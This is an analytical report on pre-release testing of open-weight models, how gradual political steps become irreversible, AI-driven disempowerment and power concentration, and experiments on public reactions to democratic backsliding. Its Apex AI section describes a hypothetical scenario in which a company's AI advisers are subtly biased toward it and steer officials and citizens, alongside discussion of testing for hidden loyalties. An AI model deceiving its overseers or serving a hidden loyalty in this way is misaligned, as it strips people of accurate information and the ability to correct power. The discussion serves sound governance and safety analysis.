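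| | Testing before release | Power to block or withdraw | Problem for open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary, for advanced closed models | Export controls, case by case | The review reportedly leaves them out |
| European Union | Mandatory for models with systemic risk | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Nobody can recall the copies |
| China | Security assessment for some public services | Regulators can act against the provider | The rules focus on services and content |

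None of these governments has a general requirement that an independent body test open-weight models for dangerous capabilities and approve them before release.

### Making the release wait for the tests

Casper and colleagues suggest a staged release, in which the developer hosts a model before publishing its weights. This would leave time to act on a warning, provided the developer publishes the weights only if the results of hosting are good enough. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access based on the evidence that a model is safe. They argue for common standards because one company can publish, with hardly any evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous.

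Kimi K3 had a hosted stage, but it was not a staged release in this sense, because Moonshot had committed to a date for publishing the weights and gave no public sign that a bad test result would change it. A longer hosted stage would also have lost Moonshot business and goodwill. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions within three days of the launch because it had too little computing power to meet demand. Publishing the weights allowed other companies to serve the customers Moonshot could not.

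For the hosted stage to work as a check, a developer would need to decide beforehand which results would stop the release. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) propose stricter triggers for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because the developer can't rely on monitoring or access controls once the weights are released. Their red lines mark unacceptable outcomes, and their yellow lines give early warning and call for stronger measures. To decide how much margin a model needs, they consider where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could cope. The proposal has some weight because its authors come from Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, as well as from Concordia AI, a safety organisation. The framework is voluntary, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specific to open-weight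 models.

Even with a fixed threshold, someone must decide which attacker the tests should imitate. A model that gives little help to a novice may help a team with laboratory experience and several years to work. Zhang proposes that testers specify the attacker in advance by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. In its gpt-oss tests, OpenAI assumed an attacker with training tools as good as its own. Other developers may assume a weaker attacker and so more easily find that their models fall below the threshold.

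Tests may also fail to give a clear answer. Zhang quotes Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping moderately funded state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The company expected that clear assurance about its next threshold might soon become difficult or impossible. The developer of a hosted model can respond to this uncertainty by releasing the model with strong safeguards and watching how people use it. The developer of an open-weight model has to decide whether uncertainty alone is a reason to withhold the weights. Withholding them whenever tests are inconclusive may mean that few highly capable models ever qualify for release, but releasing them despite the uncertainty means that tests will stop only models that are already obviously dangerous.

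### Can one country's rules help?

Critics of national rules object that a developer abroad can ignore them, and the events of 2026 support this. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, each in turn the strongest open-weight model in the UK and US cyber tests, both came from China. A US law requiring tests before publication would not have stopped either release, but it would have slowed competing American developers. Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, also objected in August that a regulatory regime would harm the industry and be out of date within 48 hours. Tech Brew suggests that the administration may have left open models out of its review because it wants American companies to release more of them.

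The objection is strongest when foreign models are already as dangerous as those a country is restricting, and weaker when a domestic developer is ahead. If an American company were about to publish a model far more capable than any open-weight rival, a US rule could delay the spread of its abilities until others caught up. The lag estimates suggest a delay of months, which could still matter to defenders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants mandatory testing of sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

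Governments could also make testing international. This happened on a modest scale with Kimi K3, when agencies from two countries tested a third country's model before its weights came out. They could do this because Moonshot offered a hosted version first. UK AISI reports that an international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue working on common methods. Another possible forum is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Xi Jinping promoted in Shanghai the day after Kimi K3's launch (Chatham House, *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3*, 2026). Shared methods would help a government trust tests done elsewhere, but they would not require a developer to delay a release.

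An agreement that did require developers to wait would need to include China and the United States, and each would worry that the other's companies were gaining an advantage by cheating. Once a developer publishes weights, any government can download them and repeat the agreed tests without inspectors or access to the developer's offices. This would often let other governments catch a developer that had ignored a bad result, but only after the weights were public. The agreement would therefore have to deter such releases with penalties, such as exclusion from foreign markets, that outweigh what the developer expects to gain by publishing.

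## How can steps that could each be undone add up to control that cannot?

The steps a group takes to entrench itself are less final than releasing a model's weights, since a later government can usually repeal a law, cancel a contract or dismiss an official. Such steps add up to control that nobody can undo only if each makes the others harder to reverse. A step can do this by weakening the people who would reverse it, protecting other steps, or making people depend on the new arrangement.

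### Steps that use up the capacity to reverse

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an opposition has a 50% chance of winning each election, independently of the others. Over three elections, it has a 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, chance of winning at least once. The government then passes five measures, such as redrawing districts, moving state advertising to friendly newspapers, cutting public funding for parties, making it harder for citizens abroad to vote, and appointing its own election officials. Each measure lowers the opposition's chance in every later election by 8 percentage points, but the opposition can repeal them all if it wins once.

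| Measures in force | Chance of winning one election | Chance of at least one win in three | Loss caused by the latest measure | Average wait for a win, with four-year terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 87.5% | – | 8 years |
| 1 | 42% | 80.5% | 7.0 points | 10 years |
| 2 | 34% | 71.3% | 9.2 points | 12 years |
| 3 | 26% | 59.5% | 11.8 points | 15 years |
| 4 | 18% | 44.9% | 14.6 points | 22 years |
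| 5 | 10% | 27.1% | 17.8 points | 40 years |

Each measure has the same effect on a single election, but does more damage over three elections than the measure before it. If the government wins one election with probability q, it wins all three with probability q³, and each equal increase in q raises q³ by more than the last. The fifth measure looks no worse than the first but does two and a half times as much damage over the three elections.

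The table has no natural point at which to raise the alarm, because nothing in the measures determines how long is too long to wait for the opposition to win. If the opposition should be more likely than not to win within three elections, the fourth measure is the first to break that condition. If the limit is two elections, the third measure is the first to break it, and if the limit is four, the fifth is.

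The opposition always has some chance of winning. If that chance were 10% per election, the opposition would have an 88% chance of winning at least one of the next 20, though 20 elections would take 80 years.

The table assumes that all five measures are in force before the first of the three elections. A government that instead passes one measure before each election runs a bigger risk of losing. The opposition then has a 42%, 34% and 26% chance of winning the successive elections, and a 72% chance of winning at least one, compared with 27% if all five measures come first. A government may still prefer to go slowly, because five measures at once might provoke voters who would tolerate them one at a time, a problem that the political scientists Zhaotian Luo and Adam Przeworski have modelled.

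### Steps that protect one another

In the election example, a single victory is enough to undo everything. But the measures could also protect one another. The old government's judges could strike down a new broadcasting law, its broadcasters could persuade voters that replacing the judges is an attack on the courts, and its election officials could have terms that outlast the next parliament. A new government that repealed the broadcasting law but left the judges in place might soon have the old law back.

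A new government may therefore have to undo all the measures together. If each of five repeals has an 80% chance of success, independently of the others, all five succeed only about 33% of the time. Undoing entrenchment is still easier than recalling a published model, because there are fewer measures than copies and a government can retry a failed repeal. But every attempt takes up part of its term, as the Polish government that took office in 2023 found with the courts its predecessor had reshaped. If a government loses the next election, its opponents can rebuild from the measures it did not repeal.

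This kind of protection lasts only while the people who provide it stay loyal. Judges retire, and broadcasters may change sides when they expect a government to fall.

### Dependence that makes reversal more expensive

A step can also become hard to reverse without anyone defending it. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models a choice between technologies that each improve as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns. If one technology gets ahead by chance, it becomes more attractive to the next user, whose choice adds to its lead. The economy can get locked in to that technology even if another would have been better. Knowing supply and demand isn't enough to predict which will win, and ordinary taxes or subsidies may not be enough to change the result.

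Railways are a simple case. The encyclopaedia entry *Path dependence* explains that a railway benefits more from a track gauge (the distance between the rails) if more of the railways it connects with also use it.

The same can happen to a tax office that uses one company's AI system. Suppose leaving would be worth $10 million to the office. Leaving costs $4 million in the first year and $2 million more each year after that, as staff who know the old procedures retire and more records end up in the company's format. In the fourth year the cost equals the benefit. From the fifth year, C, the cost of reversal, exceeds B, the most that anyone would pay for it, so the office stays, even though nobody made a decision that year. A $3 million subsidy for leaving would keep the option open for only one more year. If other offices exchange data through the same system, leaving without them costs even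 more.

*Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics* (Pierson, 2000) extended this reasoning to government and concluded that some courses of action can become "almost impossible to reverse". Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson's Path Dependence)* (2008) quotes his four reasons for expecting such feedback in politics: political goals usually require many people to act together, politics is dense with institutions, people in authority can use that authority to increase their advantage, and politics is complex and opaque. The third reason applies to the government in the election example.

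Pierson also expects political development to have critical junctures, moments that shape much of what follows. If he is right, a seemingly gradual process may include a few steps that matter far more than the others. But he adds that small or accidental events can have large consequences, so people may not recognise those steps at the time.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) applies Arthur's idea to people who delegate work to AI. Each person may gain by relying on the system's answers, but if everyone does so without agreed rules for checking them, shared standards of knowledge decline, and one careful person can't restore them. The argument is theoretical, and the lock-in it describes is not absolute, because users may stop trusting the system and change their habits if it makes enough errors.

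### What AI could add

All three mechanisms are older than AI, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could remove a limit on how far they go. The paper describes two things that keep economies, cultures and states working roughly in people's interest: deliberate action, such as voting or boycotting a company, and these systems' need for people to run them. Even a dictator needs soldiers and clerks, and so has to avoid antagonising too many people. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more than elections but is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

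AI could make people less necessary by doing their work. Labour has received about 60% of US GDP for over a century. If that income went to AI companies instead, the government could tax those companies and would have less reason to care whether citizens were educated and productive. Soldiers and police can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow a government, but automated forces might do neither. Citizens could keep all their legal rights and still lose much of their ability to reverse what the government does.

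Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, makes a similar case in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for 80,000 Hours. She points out that strikes and uprisings lose their power if machines do all the economic and military work. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she compares AI income with oil income. She estimates that oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Norway is the only democracy among them. Norway may be a democracy because it had strong institutions before it found oil, in which case established democracies might also survive large AI revenues. Or it may be one because 30% is low enough that the state still needs its taxpayers, in which case established democracies could be in danger once AI supplies most of their revenue. There are too few cases to tell which explanation is right. The comparison may also understate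 the danger, since oil states still need people to staff their armies and ministries.

AI could also make it harder for one part of society to correct another. Suppose automation removes most people's wages and the state replaces them with payments funded by taxes on AI. This relieves poverty in the short term, but citizens now depend on the state for their income, and the state no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. The public has used its influence over government to make up for lost influence over the economy, and now needs the government to stay responsive when it has less reason to.

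Dependence could grow even before AI is able to do a job. If people expect AI to take over a profession, students have less reason to learn it and companies have less reason to train them, so fewer people will be able to do the work if AI turns out not to be good enough. Competition also pushes companies to hand decisions to AI, because those that keep people in charge may lose business to those that don't. A company can return a decision to its staff only while it still has people able to make it.

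These are arguments about incentives, supported by historical comparisons. They show how AI could weaken people's control over institutions, but not how fast that would happen or whether people would prevent it.

### The Apex AI scenario

Hadshar illustrates the process with an invented company, Apex AI. In 2029, Apex develops AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists, and its systems begin to improve rapidly. Rivals in the United States and China are only months behind. The US government, afraid of losing to China, puts all American AI development under a classified council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

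By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and Paradox AI that would give the combined company control of 60% of the computing power used for American AI systems. The council's economic models predict that blocking the merger would cause an economic collapse and let China overtake the United States. Those models run on Apex's technology and are subtly biased towards Apex, but less advanced systems can't detect the bias. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers, usually models made by one of the two companies, hear that the merger is in the national interest, and the president's proposal fails.

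By 2035, Apex and Paradox executives control what the other council members learn and most of what the public learns. They could seize the council openly but don't need to.

Hadshar doesn't identify a last chance to stop this. The merger is the best candidate, because in 2032 a president was still willing to act, and nothing in the story suggests a legal obstacle. But he lacked a forecast he could trust. Human economists might have provided one, and so might AI developers with no stake in the merger, if any could still match Apex. He would also have needed enough support to withstand the companies that paid most of the government's bills.

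Stopping Apex would have been much easier in 2029, when several other developers were close enough to it in capability to advise the council. The council's designers could have given seats to one set of companies and bought advice from another. Letting Apex supply the advisers looked like an ordinary purchase, but it removed the ability to reverse later steps, because the people who might have objected got their information from Apex. Its models then protected the merger, and resistance was expensive because the government relied on AI revenue.

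By 2035, the other council members might still have the formal power to outvote Apex, but they would have to realise that they needed to. The point of no return probably lies between the failed proposal and 2035, and no event in the story marks it.

Much depends on the assumption that nobody outside Apex can detect the bias in its systems. In her notes, Hadshar acknowledges that thorough testing might make hidden loyalties easy to find. If independent testers had shown the president that the forecast was rigged, his proposal might have survived. But she worries that testers might not get enough access, or might have to rely on AI weaker than the company's.

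### Power for a few people or for AI systems

In the Apex scenario, a few people hold power. Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned that AI systems will hold it, after companies and ministries have delegated so many decisions to them that no human is effectively in charge. The same causes can lead to either outcome, and one can lead to the other. For example, executives who replace most of their staff with AI may later find that they can no longer follow what it does.

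Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she limits her work to human power mainly for simplicity, and that researchers on gradual disempowerment consider the boundary between human and AI power arbitrary. But the difference affects how control could be reversed. A ruling group has a motive to block every attempt to remove it, but its opponents know whom to bargain with, sue or arrest, and the group could choose to give up power. If AI systems run the economy by doing the separate tasks people have assigned them, there may be no group planning to keep power, but also nobody who can order its return. People might then be unable to switch the systems off without interrupting their own food and electricity supplies.

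The remedies differ too. Hadshar recommends testing AI models for secret loyalties, meaning hidden training to serve one person or group. This could prevent a coup by a company's chief executive, but it would do little about many companies each openly delegating to AI systems that work as advertised.

### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh, whose accumulative scenario ended in collapse. He argues that they describe feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would hold it back. In his view, they treat people almost as onlookers. People have organised before against technology that disrupted their lives. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s, and Hollywood writers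 went on strike over AI in 2023.

Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would spread evenly across the world, because countries differ in their institutions. The European Union, for instance, may be better placed to protect workers who lose their jobs. If enough people expect AI to take control, they could also react before the harm occurs and change how governments and companies develop AI, which could prevent the outcome they feared. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

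Jedlička's criticism makes a smooth, worldwide slide into disempowerment less plausible, but it is weaker against the mechanisms that would drive disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest, revolution and soldiers who refuse orders, but argue that AI would weaken all of them. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing, because resistance works best while employers still need workers and governments still need soldiers. Jedlička can't show that resistance will come that early. He acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, that a failed uprising can strengthen those in power, and that gradual disempowerment might continue for a long time before unrest interrupts it.

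He uses path dependence to argue that the future could take many directions, but it also supports the other side. He points out that the American Civil War helped one railway gauge replace more than twenty incompatible ones. Politics can redirect a technology, as it did there, but the new direction can be as hard to leave as the old one. Differences between countries may not last. Kulveit and colleagues warn that, unless governments coordinate, a country that limits AI to protect its citizens' influence could fall behind countries that don't.

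Rich and powerful people would be better able to resist than protesters, and most of them would also lose if a small group took control. Hadshar expects them to fight hard if they understand what is happening. But they may be preoccupied with a war or an economic crisis, or unable to tell ordinary lobbying from a permanent loss of power. The most troubling possibility is that the winners might buy them off, since anyone who owns capital could become very rich, and this would work even on people who understood what was happening.

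AI companies might also keep one another in check. If none of them gets far ahead, none can dominate as Apex did. Hadshar gives this as one of several reasons why power might stay distributed. Another is that people who distrust AI may be slower to use it, even to seize power. But the executives of several equally matched companies could still hold too much power between them, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition drives companies to hand decisions to AI. Competition therefore protects better against rule by a single company than against a general loss of human control.

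### Can institutions keep up?

Courts, regulators and parliaments have adapted to new technologies before, and Hadshar acknowledges that democracies rarely slide all the way into dictatorship. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a reason why that record might mislead. It argues that AI able to do research could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while people would think and institutions would work at about the same speed as before. It compares this to living through the past century's technological change while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. At that pace, a four-year term would bring as much technological change as 40 years do now. An opposition that had to wait three elections to repeal a measure would take office after the equivalent of many decades of technological change.

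This reply depends on AI speeding up research about tenfold. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she doubts change will continue at its usual pace, but that if it did, she would expect institutions to respond in time. She also thinks some dangers don't require a sudden leap in AI. If the institutions that ought to stop him were already weak, a head of state could have military AI trained to obey him instead of the law, even with several equally good suppliers competing for the contract.

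She is sceptical of claims that any regime would last forever, but AI could remove some of the usual reasons regimes fall. Dictators die, but AI systems could go on enforcing their wishes. And if one government ruled the world, no foreign rival could defeat it or show its citizens a better way to live.

People may have more bargaining power for a while before they have less. If AI takes over office work first, employers may compete for people who can do manual work, and Jedlička notes that many of the displaced office workers would be skilled professionals who know how to organise. Hadshar suggests using any such period to strengthen institutions. In the election example, the temporary gain would be like raising the opposition's chance of winning to 60% for two elections before the government passes its first measure. The opposition would have an 84% chance of winning at least one, but a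 victory would help it later only if it used its time in office to make the five measures harder to pass.

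## Why do people who stand to lose often react too late to gradual change?

People can use their bargaining power to protect themselves only if they realise in time that they are losing it. Some never notice the change, others notice it but disagree about whether it is dangerous, and those who agree that it is may each wait for someone else to act first. Political scientists have studied these failures mainly in countries where an elected government weakens democracy, so most of the evidence concerns voters and politicians rather than AI companies and their customers.

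### How a slow change hides in ordinary variation

Suppose a newspaper measures each month how many of a government's decisions are based on advice from a single AI company. The figure varies by chance, and the newspaper expresses it in standard deviations of that usual variation. Then the true level starts to rise by 0.2 standard deviations a month.

The newspaper could compare each reading with a fixed baseline, the level before the rise began. After t months, the expected reading is 0.2t units above that baseline. An alarm set at 3 units above the baseline seems sensible, because chance alone would trigger it in only 0.13% of months. The expected reading reaches that level in month 15.

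If the newspaper instead compares each month with the one before, the expected change is still only 0.2 units after a hundred months. Both readings contain chance variation, so the difference between them typically varies by about 1.4 units, seven times the monthly rise. An alarm set to go off at a rise of 3 units would do so in 2.4% of months during the rise and in 1.7% of months if nothing were happening, so the newspaper would learn almost nothing from it.

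Now suppose the point of no return comes in month 10, when the expected reading is only 2 units above the fixed baseline. An alarm set at 3 units will probably come too late. An alarm set at 1.5 should come in time, but it has a drawback.

| Alarm level | Expected reading reaches it | False alarms if nothing is changing | Chance of an alarm before month 10 if the rise is real | Chance of an alarm before month 10 if nothing is changing |
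|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units | Month 15 | 0.13% of months | 30% | 1% |
| 1.5 units | Month 8 | 6.7% of months | 98% | 46% |

The strict alarm may go off early by luck, but it misses the rise 70% of the time. The sensitive alarm almost always catches the rise, but it would also go off nearly half the time if there were no rise. People can reasonably ignore it, especially if they have heard it before. These figures assume that chance variation in one month is unrelated to chance variation in the next. Real variation often comes in runs that look like trends, which makes a real rise harder to identify.

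A sudden jump of 5 units is easier to detect. The strict alarm would catch it in the first month 98% of the time, and even a newspaper that compared each month only with the previous one would catch it 92% of the time. Publishing a model's weights is usually a sudden change of this kind.

The newspaper also needs a fixed baseline from before the rise began. If it starts measuring in month 6, when the level has already risen by 1.2 units, it will treat that level as normal, and the expected reading will not reach the strict alarm until month 21.

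Many people seem to judge politics by comparing it with the recent past. Orosz, Salamon and colleagues argue in *Cracks in the System* that citizens tend to evaluate each small violation by itself, find it tolerable, and become less concerned as similar ones follow. They call the result "creeping normality".

### When voters see every step and still allow it

Better measurement would not help people who already see the change and accept it. In *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, Luo and Przeworski (2023) ask why people don't react in time to steps that lead to a catastrophe for them. In their model, democracy may fail even though voters can see what the government is doing.

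The model, which *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail, has an incumbent, a challenger who may differ from one term to the next, and an electorate that acts as one person. Voters value democracy only because it lets them replace a leader with a better one.

Policies lie on a line, with the voters' favourite at 0 and the incumbent's somewhere between 0 and 1. The challenger's favourite is 0 with probability γ and otherwise −1, which is further from the voters' favourite than the incumbent's is. In each term the incumbent chooses whether to subvert democracy, and the voters choose whether to support him. He stays in office if they support him, and with probability φ if they don't. φ starts at 0, and each act of subversion can raise it by an unpredictable amount.

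Voters face a dilemma when the incumbent is subverting democracy and the challenger is an extremist. Keeping the incumbent gives them better policy now, but makes it harder to remove him later. In a simplified calculation of how they might choose, their loss from a policy is the square of its distance from 0.

- Take an incumbent at 0.3 when only one challenger in five is ideal (γ = 0.2). Replacing him with an extremist would raise the voters' loss this term from 0.09 to 1. Being able to replace him next term is worth only 0.2 × 0.09, or about 0.02. Voters keep him, so he has no reason to stop.
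- Take an incumbent at 0.9 when four challengers in five are ideal (γ = 0.8). An extremist would raise the loss by only 0.19, from 0.81 to 1, while the chance of an ideal leader next term is worth 0.8 × 0.81, or about 0.65. Voters want him out whoever is running against him. Since good behaviour would not save him, subversion is his only hope of staying.

The full model also includes all later terms, but it has the same two routes to backsliding. In an earlier version of the paper, from December 2021, Luo and Przeworski called these routes "populism" and "polarization".

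Voters can stop backsliding in cases between these extremes because they will support the incumbent only if he doesn't interfere with elections, and the threat of losing their support deters him. Luo and Przeworski conclude that democracy is safe when opposing politicians are neither very attractive nor very unattractive to citizens. They add that citizens must let the more appealing incumbents gain some security in office, presumably because a leader who expects to lose anyway has little to gain from restraint.

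On the populist route, voters knowingly consent, so they aren't taken by surprise. *The Public's Response to Democratic Backsliding* (Clayton, 2022) describes a 2022 version of Luo and Przeworski's model differently. In that account, an incumbent takes so many small steps that citizens recognise him as an autocrat only when they can no longer remove him. Luo and Przeworski's own summary of the published paper doesn't mention this kind of surprise. The difference matters for policy because information could help people who would otherwise find out too late, but not people who have already decided that the bargain is worth it.

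Customers of a leading AI company could resemble the voters who keep a popular incumbent. If the company's system is much better than the alternatives and good rivals rarely appear, the ability to switch seems worth little. Each customer may renew its contract even though it clearly sees its dependence growing.

### Why people need a shared line

Luo and Przeworski's electorate acts as one person, but a real electorate has to coordinate. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, argues that officials respect limits on their power only if it is in their interest. Citizens can make it so by punishing violations together, whereas one person's protest achieves little. As Clayton summarises the argument, citizens have to agree on which rights are fundamental and on when somebody has violated them. If they disagree about either, a leader can infringe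 their rights without risking his position.

Gradual steps make the second kind of agreement difficult. Suppose a ruler plans ten steps, and ten groups of citizens each have a different limit. The most watchful group objects from step 1, the next from step 2, and so on. At the start, any four groups could remove him together, but each step weakens his opponents, so removing him takes one more group each time.

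After three steps, three groups object and it would take seven to remove him. After six steps, six groups object and it would take all ten. After the seventh step, even all ten would fail. The number of groups objecting grows with every step but always stays below the number needed. If all ten groups had agreed in advance to object at step 3, he would have faced ten opponents when seven were enough, and if he had known this, he would have stopped at step 2. Agreeing on any other step up to step 6 would also have worked, so the exact step matters less than that all the groups choose the same one.

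Regular elections can provide such a line. Fearon (2011), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, points out that people who each have their own impression of a government's performance find it hard to coordinate a protest. But when an election has a known date and known rules, everyone can see if the government suspends it or blatantly rigs it. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* similarly says that a constitution needs public and sufficiently clear limits to enforce itself.

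A government that wants to entrench itself can avoid giving this signal by holding every election on time and tilting the conditions in its favor beforehand. *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard and Kaufman, 2021) draws on sixteen cases from Latin America, Eastern Europe, Africa and the United States. It lists three causes of backsliding, which are polarization, the ruler's control of the legislature, and the incremental nature of abuses. It finds that incremental abuses "divide and disorient oppositions".

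A company may gain control over important decisions without any scheduled event. Countries don't hold regular votes on whether a ministry should still be able to work without its AI supplier, so people who worry about this have no obvious day on which to object together.

### Why people disagree about what a step means

Even a public that wants to defend a shared line may be unable to tell whether a leader has crossed it, because many steps have an innocent explanation. A government that replaces judges may want to capture the courts or to remove corrupt officials. Grillo and colleagues describe a model of this uncertainty by Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, in which a leader proposes an institutional reform. Voters don't know whether he is an ideologue, who wants only the policies that the reform makes possible, or a "closet autocrat", who also wants to use it to gain more power.

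Voters in this model re-elect a leader if his reform stays below a certain limit. They tolerate a bigger reform if they think closet autocrats are rare, or if they want big policy changes. In one outcome of the model, both honest leaders and closet autocrats propose the most extensive reform that voters will accept, so voters can't tell from the proposal which kind of leader they have. Even voters who care deeply about democracy may then re-elect an autocrat and regret it. They could protect themselves with a stricter limit, but it would also create false alarms, stopping honest leaders from carrying out reforms the voters want.

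Someone better informed could warn the people who stand to lose, but they may have reason to doubt the warning. In a 2021 model by Miller, which Grillo and colleagues describe, citizens can't see whether the incumbent is trying to subvert democracy. An opposition leader gets an imperfect signal and can call on them to mobilise. Since she takes office if they overthrow him, she may be tempted to raise a false alarm. If citizens are very ready to mobilise, she is more tempted to do so, and an incumbent who expects false accusations anyway has more reason to attempt a power grab. Greater readiness to mobilise can therefore make democracy less stable. AI companies have the same problem when they warn about a rival's power, because they would gain customers if people believed them.

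Courts and legislators know more than most voters, but they may also hold back from stopping a leader. Grillo and colleagues describe a 2023 model by Howell and co-authors in which a body such as a legislature can block a leader's requests for more authority. The legislature disagrees with the leader in normal times but might agree in an emergency, so it grants him some extra power in case it later wants him to use it. If it blocks his next request, he still keeps the power it has already granted. Each concession becomes the new starting point, and his authority can keep growing.

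Voters may also change the standard by which they judge a leader. In a model by Grillo and Prato, people compare a leader's policy with what they expected. If he first attacks democratic norms, they expect the worst. If he then adopts a milder policy than they feared, they feel relieved and support him more than if he had never attacked the norms. The effect is stronger among people who care about democracy, because the attack frightens them more.

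These models imply opposite tactics for an ambitious leader. He should begin with small steps that reveal little if voters are trying to work out his intentions, but with a large step followed by restraint if they judge him against their latest expectations.

### Do people recognise an early step?

In August 2022, Clayton surveyed 2,914 American adults, about half Democrats and half Republicans, to find out whether people recognise "groundwork", meaning a step that makes a later power grab possible. One group read that a party in another state's legislature had passed a law letting the legislature review the counting of ballots and accept or reject election results. A second group read the same text and also read that the party then lost the following election, claimed with very little evidence that it had been rigged, and used the law to reject the result. A control group read about an action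 that did not threaten democracy.

| What respondents read about | Saw a threat to democracy | Supported the action |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless action | 43.8% | 58.4% |
| The new law | 64.8% | 44.5% |
| The new law and its use to reject an election | 75.1% | About a third |

Most respondents saw the law as a threat before anyone had used it, but nearly 45% of them supported it. The law explains only part of this alarm, because 44% also saw a threat in the harmless action. The law raised that share by 21 percentage points, and its use added another ten. In a second experiment, Clayton found that people saw less of a threat in the law, and supported it more, when politicians justified it as strengthening democracy.

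*How Ordinary Citizens Detect and Evaluate Democratic Regression* tested a wider range of steps in the United Kingdom, the United States, Germany, Denmark and Spain. Representative samples of 1,000 respondents read invented newspaper articles about small changes to elections, civil liberties or the rule of law in their own country, such as fewer polling stations or a new way of nominating judges. Respondents could detect democratic regression, but mostly when it concerned elections. They were less likely to detect it or disapprove of it when leaders justified it in a way that fitted the respondents' own political views. The paper describes these results as very preliminary and was written before the main analysis was done, so they deserve much less weight than Clayton's.

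If people do recognise threats to elections more easily than other threats, they may not notice power concentrating through AI, because most of the steps in that process, such as buying software or replacing staff, have no obvious connection to elections.

A preregistered experiment, meaning one whose predictions were published before the data were collected, gives little support for the idea that teaching people how gradual change works helps them react in time. Orosz and colleagues randomly assigned 1,175 Hungarian adults to one of three short reading exercises. One explained how authoritarian rule builds up through small legal changes, appointments based on loyalty, and subtle fear. Another described signs that such a regime is weakening, such as defections by insiders and public ridicule. The control group read about healthy competition. Everyone then explained the main point in their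 own words, as if to a younger person, and rated five statements of the kind an authoritarian leader might make, such as that independent courts must not stand in the way of the nation's interests.

The lesson on gradual build-up mostly did not make people more sensitive to these statements, although the researchers expected it to. Compared with the control group, people who received it did not agree significantly less with the statements, find them more authoritarian, or see a greater threat to democracy. Their moral outrage was 0.17 standard deviations higher, which was barely statistically significant. The lesson on cracks in a regime worked on all these measures, with effects of about 0.3 standard deviations. Neither lesson changed people's agreement with a real bill to restrict foreign-funded civil society groups and independent media.

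Orosz and colleagues suggest that Hungarians had heard about democratic erosion for over a decade and so learned little new from the lesson. Information about a gradual decline may also leave people resigned if it doesn't show them a way out. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them. It also measured how people reacted to leaders' statements immediately after the lesson, not whether they could spot a series of institutional changes over several years. A similar lesson might work better in a country where democratic erosion has only begun.

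### Do people turn against a leader who keeps going?

Most experiments show respondents a single action, but real backsliding gives people several chances to change their minds. Yeung (2025), in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, therefore showed 4,234 American adults six actions, three months apart, by an imaginary state governor. The governor shared each respondent's policy views and, unless the respondent was an independent, their party. After each action, respondents said whether they would vote to recall the governor (remove him before his term ends).

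Three of the groups read about six actions by the governor that weakened democracy. He barred election officials from accepting money from non-partisan charities, supervised police investigations of politicians, banned rallies by extremists of the opposing party, ruled by executive order, approved a redistricting plan that favoured his party, and proposed to abolish a bipartisan election commission. An earlier sample of the public had ranked these actions by severity. One group read about them from mildest to most severe, another from most severe to mildest, and a third in a mixed order. A fourth group read about six controversial actions that were not undemocratic, such as vetoing a bill.

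Starting with the most severe action turned people against the governor fastest. About 52% voted for a recall after the first step, compared with 30% of those who saw the mildest action first. In the group that saw the actions get worse, 54% had still not voted for a recall after two steps. The mixed order was about as safe for the governor as the order of increasing severity. These results support the advice to begin with small steps over the idea that a leader gains by shocking people first.

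By the sixth step, the order of the governor's actions no longer mattered. In each of the three groups, only 18 to 19% had never voted for a recall. Yeung suggests that some people may add up a governor's actions until the total reaches a limit. This would explain why the most severe action had such an early effect and why all three groups ended with similar results. People who add up the steps use something like a fixed baseline, so they are less likely to miss gradual change than the newspaper that looks back only one month.

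This is only limited comfort, for two reasons. First, 60% of the group that saw no undemocratic actions also voted for a recall at some point, so respondents seem to have found it easy to dismiss an imaginary governor. Second, nothing the governor did could affect the recall vote, so someone who waited until the fifth step could remove him as easily as someone who acted at once. Outside the experiment, a leader's earlier steps might make that vote unwinnable, and the delay caused by starting small could be enough to keep him in power.

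### Partisanship or failure to notice?

Earlier experiments had bleaker results than Yeung's. Participants typically chose between two invented candidates, one of whom shared their party or policies but had behaved undemocratically. Yeung cites a study in which Graham and Svolik concluded that only a small fraction of Americans put democratic principles first when they vote. Frederiksen found that people usually recognise undemocratic behaviour by politicians on their own side, but often vote for them anyway.

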